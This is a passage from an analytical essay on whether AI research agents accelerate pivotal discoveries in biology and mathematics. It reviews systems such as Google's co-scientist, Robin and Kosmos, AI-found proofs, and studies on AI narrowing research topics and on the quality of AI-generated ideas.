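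The same article includes an example in which faster analysis would do little to shorten a customer's wait unless the laboratory also reorganised its queue. Claude Opus 5 analysed a chemical sample's raw data in under 25 minutes, a job that usually takes a chemist half an hour to an hour. The contract laboratory's report on that sample had arrived four days after the first measurement, mainly because samples wait their turn and other work comes up.

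People using more specialised AI have made more progress with enzymes. Jennifer Doudna's team designed a new version of TnpB, a tiny relative of the CRISPR enzymes, and showed that it can bind and cut DNA, according to Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena*. People directed the project and aimed for a particular function from the start, so they knew which test to run.

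### Ideas for experiments

Other agents propose hypotheses for people to test. Google's AI co-scientist is a group of agents that generate ideas, criticise them and rank them in a tournament (Gottweis, Weng et al., *Towards an AI co-scientist*, 2025). José Penadés's laboratory at Imperial College London had spent years studying how certain pieces of virus-like DNA spread between very different species of bacteria. Penadés gave the system the same question, and after two days its top suggestion was the laboratory's unpublished finding that the DNA borrows tails from different viruses.

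The system built on earlier research, so it didn't do a decade of work in two days. New Scientist's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* (2025) reports that its input included a 2023 paper by Penadés's team about how this DNA takes tails from viruses. The co-scientist combined published clues into the right next step. That is a real skill, and Amodei thinks it could produce hundreds of discoveries. But the clues came from years of experiments, and people had framed the question.

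The co-scientist has also suggested treatments for liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver). *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan et al., 2025) used miniature livers grown from human cells to test drugs from three classes that the co-scientist proposed. Two of the classes reduced scarring, which is a high success rate but from a tiny sample. A specialist told New Scientist that these drugs were already known to act against fibrosis.

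Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, carried out more of the research cycle. Ghareeb and colleagues (2025) asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed making the cells at the back of the eye better at clearing debris, and suggested drugs to test. People ran the tests, and Robin analysed the results and proposed the next round. One of its later suggestions, the glaucoma drug ripasudil, worked well in cells. Nobody has shown that ripasudil helps patients with the disease. If it does, Robin will have found a valuable new use for an existing drug, but not a technique that other biologists can use.

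A later system, Kosmos, is one of the few whose errors have been measured. It reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of analysis code in one run. In *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener and colleagues had independent scientists check statements from its reports, and 79 percent were accurate. Statements based on data analysis were accurate 86 percent of the time and those based on the literature 82 percent, but those that combined and interpreted the findings only 58 percent. A biologist who acted on Kosmos's interpretations would therefore often run the wrong experiment, which can waste months.

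### Mathematics

AI has made dramatic progress in mathematics. Mathematicians don't need to experiment on cells or animals, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

In 2026 OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9 percent. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, says about 45 percent of the papers have proof code that a computer can check.

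A success rate of 9 percent is very high for open research problems. A mathematician who spent a week on each of 4,000 such problems would need about 80 years. In biology, a failed project may use up a year and a grant, but here each failure used only some computing time. OpenAI could therefore try every problem on the list without predicting which ones it could solve.

The result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water flow, shows what AI can do with far more effort on one problem. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that such a flow can blow up under a smooth outside force, as Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).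 About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours.

That is 880,000 hours of work, finished in less than four days. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to do it. If the proof had required breeding one generation of mice, which takes about ten weeks, the project would have taken 20 times as long, no matter how many agents worked on it.

As with ART, who had the idea is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, in which the fluid blows up with no outside force. They too relied heavily on AI, according to Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced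 Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). The two results came about ten weeks apart, as did the first two papers on programmable cutting with CRISPR. In both cases several people could already tell which approach was likely to work. OpenAI's agents may therefore have saved little time compared with the other team, although that team might have needed years without AI.

The Riemann hypothesis, proved with AI in November 2026, had been open since 1859. It concerns the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the prime numbers, and implies that the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be. A standard formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are below any number *x*. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that, if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by less than

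√*x* × ln *x* ÷ 8π

for every *x* above 2,657. Below 10²⁰ there are about 2.2 billion billion primes, so the error is under 19 billion, or less than one in 100 million. Mathematicians have proved a great many such results on the condition that the hypothesis holds, and all of them are now theorems.

### Are any of these results pivotal?

In biology, AI agents have not yet produced anything that meets the rule. ART may qualify one day, but nobody can use it for anything yet. The binders and drug suggestions are useful for particular proteins or diseases. Biology already produces many results like these, and agents may soon produce many more.

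Google announced its co-scientist in February 2025. If agents had raised the rate of pivotal inventions tenfold since then, from one every two years to five a year, about nine would have appeared by December 2026. Several could have gone unrecognized so far, but no technique invented by an agent is spreading through laboratories as quickly as CRISPR did. Amodei's forecast therefore has no direct support from biology so far, though this is not yet evidence against it, because the forecast starts when powerful AI arrives and laboratories put it to use.

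Limited access is part of the reason. When Anthropic described the binders in August, it was blocking life-science research in its most capable public model because the same skills could help someone make a biological weapon, so most biologists could not repeat the work with the best tools. This limit is an example of what Amodei calls human constraints, and his own company imposes it for reasons he shares.

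Judging the mathematics is harder because a famous problem is not necessarily a pivotal one. Mathematicians already assumed the Riemann hypothesis when they needed it, so the proof adds more certainty than new abilities, and engineers will simulate air and water much as they did before. A proof becomes pivotal when its method helps solve many other problems, as 17th-century calculus did. After a few months, it is too soon to tell whether any of these methods will. Even if only one in 100 of the 372 problems led to such a method, that would be three or four from a single batch.

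The most likely pivotal invention in mathematics is the AI system itself. A tool that makes progress on a tenth of the open problems it tries would help in nearly every branch of the subject, and nobody could try thousands of problems at once before. Research agents may also be a pivotal invention in biology. AlphaFold is on the list as an instrument that people built and other people used. Agents could join it in the same way, as microscopes did, without inventing a pivotal technique themselves.

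### Why mathematics is ahead

Anthropic observes that most recent AI discoveries have been in areas where verification is fast. Benjamin Jones's model of research explains why fast verification matters so much. In mathematics, AI can do nearly all the tasks, from trying an idea to checking the proof. If it can do 99 percent of them, research can speed up by a factor of at most 10,000, assuming bottlenecks of typical strength (θ = −1). If it can do half, as might be true in a biology laboratory, the limit is a factor of 4.

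The enzyme search is consistent with this. 张 reports that such an analysis would take experts weeks or months. Suppose it would have taken three months, and that finding out what ART does takes another two years of lab work. The agents did the search in a day, which would shorten the whole project from 27 months to about 24, a speedup of about 1.1 times. The saving from AI was similar for the lung drug rentosertib.

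The gap between mathematics and biology still overstates how much laboratory work slows AI research, because mathematics has other advantages. A computer can check millions of practice proofs, so developers can train models on mathematics in a way they can't yet match for experiments. The models may therefore be better at mathematics than at biology, as Kosmos's low accuracy in interpreting results also suggests. AI companies have also spent heavily on famous mathematical problems, while Anthropic's biology group had existed for only a few months when it announced ART. Some of the gap should close as models get better at biology, even if experiments get no faster.

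Human review is becoming a bottleneck in mathematics too. About 400 of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came without checkable code. If a human referee needed 40 hours for each, checking them would take about eight years of full-time work. AI can remove much of this work by translating proofs into Lean, but mathematicians still have to read the results and decide which of them matter.

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, but some biological claims are easier to check than others. A laboratory can test within weeks, and for a modest price, whether two proteins bind, and agents have already doubled the usual success rate in these tests. Learning what an unknown enzyme does takes an open-ended series of experiments, and learning whether a drug slows Alzheimer's disease takes years of watching patients. If slow verification is the main obstacle, AI discoveries in biology should come first in protein binding,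 then in enzyme function, and last in Alzheimer's drugs, and laboratories that make their tests faster and cheaper will gain the most from better agents.

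## Does AI steer science towards new questions or familiar ones?

AI agents have done best where answers are quick to check, which may encourage researchers to use them on questions that already have plenty of data and accepted tests. Several pivotal inventions began with other kinds of questions. NIH reviewers thought gene targeting was hopeless, and few biologists cared about CRISPR's repeats during the ten years Mojica spent studying them. Extra research therefore raises the rate of pivotal inventions only if enough of it goes to unusual questions. If AI tripled the number of research projects but the share devoted to unusual questions fell by two thirds, the number of unusual projects would stay the same.

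### A study of 41 million papers

The largest study of this problem is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2026), which covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao and colleagues trained a language model, BERT, to recognise papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts. They trained it first on papers from eight leading AI journals and conferences, then on a wider set of AI publications.

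Twelve experts labelled a sample of papers without seeing the model's answers. The model's F1-score against their labels was 0.875, where 1 would mean it missed no AI papers and wrongly flagged none. It identified 310,957 papers as using AI, or 0.75 percent of the total. This definition of AI includes decades-old statistical methods as well as chatbots.

Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project after 7.3 years on average, compared with 8.7 years for those who did not. AI may not explain the whole difference, because productive and well-funded laboratories probably adopt new tools sooner. The advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, but they may still have differed in other ways.

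Some of the gap may also come from how the study classified people. Its career analysis counted anyone with at least one paper that used AI as an AI scientist, and prolific authors have more chances to write one. If AI papers were spread at random, someone with 10 papers would have a 7 percent chance of having at least one AI paper, and someone with 100 would have a 53 percent chance.

To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a program that turns each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field, found the centre of each group, and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the median distance was 4.63 percent shorter for AI papers. AI papers covered a narrower range of topics in all six fields and in more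 than 70 percent of the 200-plus subfields.

Hao and colleagues also measured how much researchers who follow up the same paper engage with one another's work. Ten papers citing the same original form 45 pairs, and engagement is the share of pairs in which one paper cites the other. Engagement was 22 percent lower when the original used AI, the equivalent of seven linked pairs instead of nine. New fields usually have dense links of this kind. The team describes AI research as forming "lonely crowds" around popular topics, with more overlapping work.

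However, papers that cited an AI paper covered a range of subjects about 3.5 percent wider than papers that cited other work. AI results therefore seem to be useful across many subjects, even though AI papers cluster together.

### Does AI cause the narrowing?

The 4.63 percent figure is a difference in distance between two groups of papers, one of which makes up less than 1 percent of the literature. It does not mean that science as a whole has lost nearly a twentieth of its topics. Papers that share any one method probably cover a narrower range of topics than papers that use all the others. It would be fairer to compare AI with another widely used tool, such as PCR or electron microscopy.

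AI could still plausibly narrow research by drawing scientists who want to use it towards subjects with large data sets and away from others. Hao and colleagues found that the amount of AI researchers used on a topic was related to how much data was available, but had almost no relation to the topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding. They acknowledge that their study cannot establish that scientists are changing subjects for this reason.

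Randomly giving AI to some scientists and not others would be a better test. A 2024 study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers appeared to describe such an experiment, but MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data (*What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*, Quanta Magazine, 2025).

Most of the papers also predate AI research agents. In 2015 a typical AI program might have sorted medical images or predicted a patient's risk, but a person would have chosen the research question. Hao and colleagues see similar patterns since 2023, though they call this part of the analysis preliminary. According to *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), nobody had directly tested whether agents that carry out whole studies make research more uniform.

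Chatbots have not had a clear effect on the range of topics scientists study either. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared the words and technical terms in papers from before and after 2022. The diversity of topics hardly changed in physics and mathematics. Computer science papers became more alike, but the study attributes this to the field's existing shift towards deep learning and generative AI.

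### More ideas than laboratories can test

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026) reported a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, while about 25 percent said theirs had shrunk.

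In a survey of scientists described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. Of the scientists who saved time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking AI's output. The survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. Google, which sells AI, led the study.

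In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) reports that most of the scientists said AI gave them more insights from other disciplines and broadened research agendas, yet about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. Both could be true, because AI may show a biologist unfamiliar ideas and also make the most obvious next experiment so easy that the biologist does that instead.

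When a laboratory already has more ideas than it can test, choosing well among them matters more than adding new ones. Similarly, a better laboratory model of a disease can be more useful than a tenfold increase in drug candidates. Codreanu told Gamble that the survey did not measure the quality of the untested hypotheses.

People still make many of these choices. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it for a general direction, but they usually supplied the ideas for specific research questions themselves and asked it to refine or assess them. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), an Anthropic study of 207,049 research sessions found that scientists used Claude most where it already performed well, and not on the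 problems they considered hardest.

Scientists' own caution could therefore narrow research even if AI offers varied ideas. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving 26 language models the puzzles behind recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They asked the papers' authors to rate the models' hypotheses and received 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced hypotheses as varied as those of the human authors, while older models without this step tended to produce similar ones.

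The scientists preferred hypotheses that resembled their own work. When choosing which ones to pursue, they gave a hypothesis's chance of being true about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty. Medical scientists were the keenest to pursue AI's suggestions, and the range of topics in medical papers narrowed after 2022. This fits Bao and colleagues' explanation that people filter a varied set of suggestions down to familiar ones, but many other things changed in medicine in those years.

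### Is AI too obedient to make a breakthrough?

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, wrote *The Einstein AI model* (2025) in reply to Amodei's essay. He agrees that one or two great advances a year account for most scientific progress, but expects current methods to produce "a country of yes-men on servers" instead of a country of geniuses.

Wolf's argument draws on his own career. He was an excellent student who could predict exam questions, but he became a mediocre researcher because he struggled to question what he had learned. AI developers train and test their models on hard questions with known answers, much like exams. Wolf thinks a breakthrough requires asking whether the textbooks are wrong, as Copernicus did when he proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun. He argues that a model that has learned to give the expected answer is unlikely to do this.

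Bao and colleagues found some evidence for the "yes-men" part. They counted null hypotheses, which predict no effect where people expect one. Only 0.8 percent of the human authors' papers proposed one, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6 percent of the cases where a paper proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did. Training models to please users does not seem to be the main reason, because models without that training were not consistently better. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contain few null hypotheses because journals seldom publish them.

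But most pivotal inventions in biology did not require anyone to reject an accepted theory. The discovery of reverse transcriptase did contradict the common belief that genetic information passes only from DNA to RNA, but DNA sequencing, PCR and BLAST solved problems that biologists already recognised. An AI system too conventional to challenge accepted theories, as Copernicus did, could still invent tools like these.

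Wolf's biological example, CRISPR, also fits his argument poorly. He writes that biologists had regarded CRISPR as a bacterial immune system since the 1980s, until Doudna and Charpentier saw that it could edit genes. But nobody linked it to immunity until 2003, and most of the wait for CRISPR gene editing was for data and experiments, not for someone to defy accepted opinion.

Wolf also wrote that language models had not yet created new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. The mathematical results of 2026 have made that claim out of date, but he had already said that he expected AI to produce elegant proofs and that these would not meet his standard. He wanted to see AI connect separate areas of mathematics in a way that opens up a new area.

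### How good are AI's research ideas?

Experiments on AI's ideas give a more direct answer, although most concern AI research, where a project needs only a computer. In the best-known series, more than 100 researchers who study language software wrote ideas or reviewed them without knowing which came from AI. Reviewers rated AI's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average and the researchers' ideas 4.84, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

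The follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), tested whether the ideas worked. It randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea to carry out. AI had generated 24 of the ideas, and experts had written the other 19. Reviewers then scored the finished projects. The table shows how much the average scores changed from those the same ideas received before they were carried out.

| Score | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
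|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone carried out the ideas, reviewers scored AI's ideas 6.00 for expected effectiveness and human ideas 4.83. Afterwards, AI's ideas scored 4.13 and human ideas 4.78, though a difference that small could be chance. Reviewers of an untested idea have to guess how the experiment will turn out, and they evidently guessed optimistically about AI's proposals. The selection method may have added to this optimism, because the AI system generated 4,000 ideas on each topic and ranked them in a tournament, which favored ideas that looked good before testing.

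The result was disappointing for AI, but it did not show that AI's ideas were useless. The ideas from a 2024 system ended up roughly as good as those of human experts, and the system could produce thousands of them. But a pivotal invention depends on the best few ideas, and we can learn almost nothing about those from a sample of 24.

Some AI-generated ideas that seem new come from earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to search for the sources of 50 AI-written research proposals. The experts judged that 24 percent paraphrased or borrowed heavily from earlier work without credit. Ordinary reviewers might miss this because they do not search for a source.

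Newer models have not clearly closed the gap. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared ideas from AI agents, some using models released that year, with ideas from human papers. Reviewers scored the agents' ideas about 11 points lower overall, and 15 to 26 points lower on their chances of success. The reviewers did not know the source, but they labelled the AI documents as AI-generated far more often than the human ones, so their opinion of AI may have influenced the scores. The comparison also favours the human ideas because researchers have usually abandoned the ideas that failed before they finish a paper.

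Judging ideas is a separate skill, and AI's record there has improved. In Bao and colleagues' tests of older models, no AI judge's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. The judges gave almost everything a fairly good score and rated AI's hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's scores for 72 AI-generated ideas had an average correlation of 0.59 with three experts' scores, compared with 0.57 among the experts themselves.

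Agreement with experts is a limited test, because experts can be wrong about the ideas that matter most, as Capecchi's reviewers were. *HindSight* (2026) checked whether 200 AI-generated ideas resembled papers published later. Ideas that an AI judge had scored as more novel were less likely to match a later paper, with a correlation of −0.29. The AI judge may have given high scores to ideas that only sounded original. But a good idea on a neglected question would also fail to match, because few people were working on it.

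### Could AI slow science down?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Wolf, arguing in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that AI may reduce progress even if it helps every scientist who uses it. They start from what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. One of those measures, the disruption index, is disputed, but the fall in research productivity does not depend on it.

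In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, extra papers can hold back new ideas. Scientists can read only so many papers, and when a field produces too many, they fall back on the ones that are already famous. An author with a strange idea then has little chance of attracting attention, so it is safer to write something conventional. If this is right, AI that makes papers easier to write will make the problem worse. Narayanan and Kapoor compare using AI this way to widening a road when the queue is at a toll booth.

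They also fear that AI will spread errors and bad theories. Even before chatbots, mistakes in using machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. A program can also make accurate predictions from a false theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements well by adding more and more small circles to the orbits. AI could lead scientists to keep a wrong theory for longer by improving its predictions.

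Their last concern is human understanding. The mathematician William Thurston proved many of the main theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, and other mathematicians then left the subject. Good problems remained, but newcomers found Thurston's proofs hard to follow and thought there was little credit left to win. AI that solves hundreds of problems at a time could drive people out of many fields in the same way.

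A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that the essay describes AI much like the language models of July 2025, whereas the AI leaders it criticises are talking about far more capable systems. An AI system that can do a scientist's whole job could read every paper, including the obscure ones, and check the calculations in each. Limited attention would then matter much less, except where people still have to decide which results deserve money and laboratory time.

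Human understanding is also less essential in medicine than in pure mathematics. AlphaFold does not explain how a protein folds, but biologists can use the structures it predicts. Patients can benefit from a drug before anyone knows how it works. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some fields aim mainly at practical results. They give good reasons to expect progress to grow much more slowly than the number of papers. To show that progress would be slower with AI than without it, they would need evidence that the harm exceeds the hours saved and the discoveries made, and nobody has measured this.

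### Directing AI towards neglected questions

If AI is used mostly where data is plentiful, funders could redirect it by paying for data on neglected subjects. Hao and colleagues want AI systems that help scientists collect new kinds of observations, not just analyse existing ones better. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, a page about the same research, calls for AI "tuned to surprise". Such a system would look for results that contradict its predictions and suggest new measurements to explain them. This would bring AI closer to inventing tools, which make up most of the pivotal inventions in biology.

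Nobody seems to have tested whether new data would draw AI research into neglected areas. A funder could test this by listing 40 subjects with little data, choosing 20 at random and paying for a large public data set on each. If AI research and new findings then grew faster in those 20 than in the other 20, the funding would be working.

AI could also help laboratories choose which studies to run from their backlogs. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) proposes ranking possible studies by plausibility, cost and how much uncertainty the result would remove. An experiment that rules out a whole line of research may be more useful than one likely to give a small positive result. Ranking studies this way would favour some of the null hypotheses that current models seldom propose.

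Bao and colleagues tested one part of such a system. They trained a fairly small model on the scientists' ratings and showed it pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. In biology, its choice of the more novel hypothesis matched the scientist's 69 percent of the time, while existing AI judges did little better than chance. For comparison, reviewers of conference papers agreed with one another about 61 percent of the time when choosing between two papers.

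A laboratory that used this model to find the most popular ideas might become even more conventional, because it would be copying scientists' preference for probable results. But the model can score an idea's novelty separately from its chance of being true. A funder could therefore reserve a tenth of its budget for ideas that score high on novelty and low on probability, choose among them by lottery, and compare the results after ten years with those of its ordinary grants.

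Narayanan and Kapoor would rather AI companies build tools that find errors in scientific code. They also want developers to test whether a research tool improves users' understanding and how it affects a field when everyone adopts it, as well as whether it saves time. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise describes validation as the new bottleneck and calls for support for peer review and for data sets that agents can use easily.

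Wolf proposes that developers test a model by taking a recent discovery it has not learned about and seeing whether it begins to ask the questions that led there. *HindSight* similarly compares AI's ideas with later papers, but it rewards a model for anticipating any published work, including routine work. A version limited to pivotal inventions would be closer to Wolf's test, but it would have very few cases, and developers would have to remove every trace of the later discovery from the training data.
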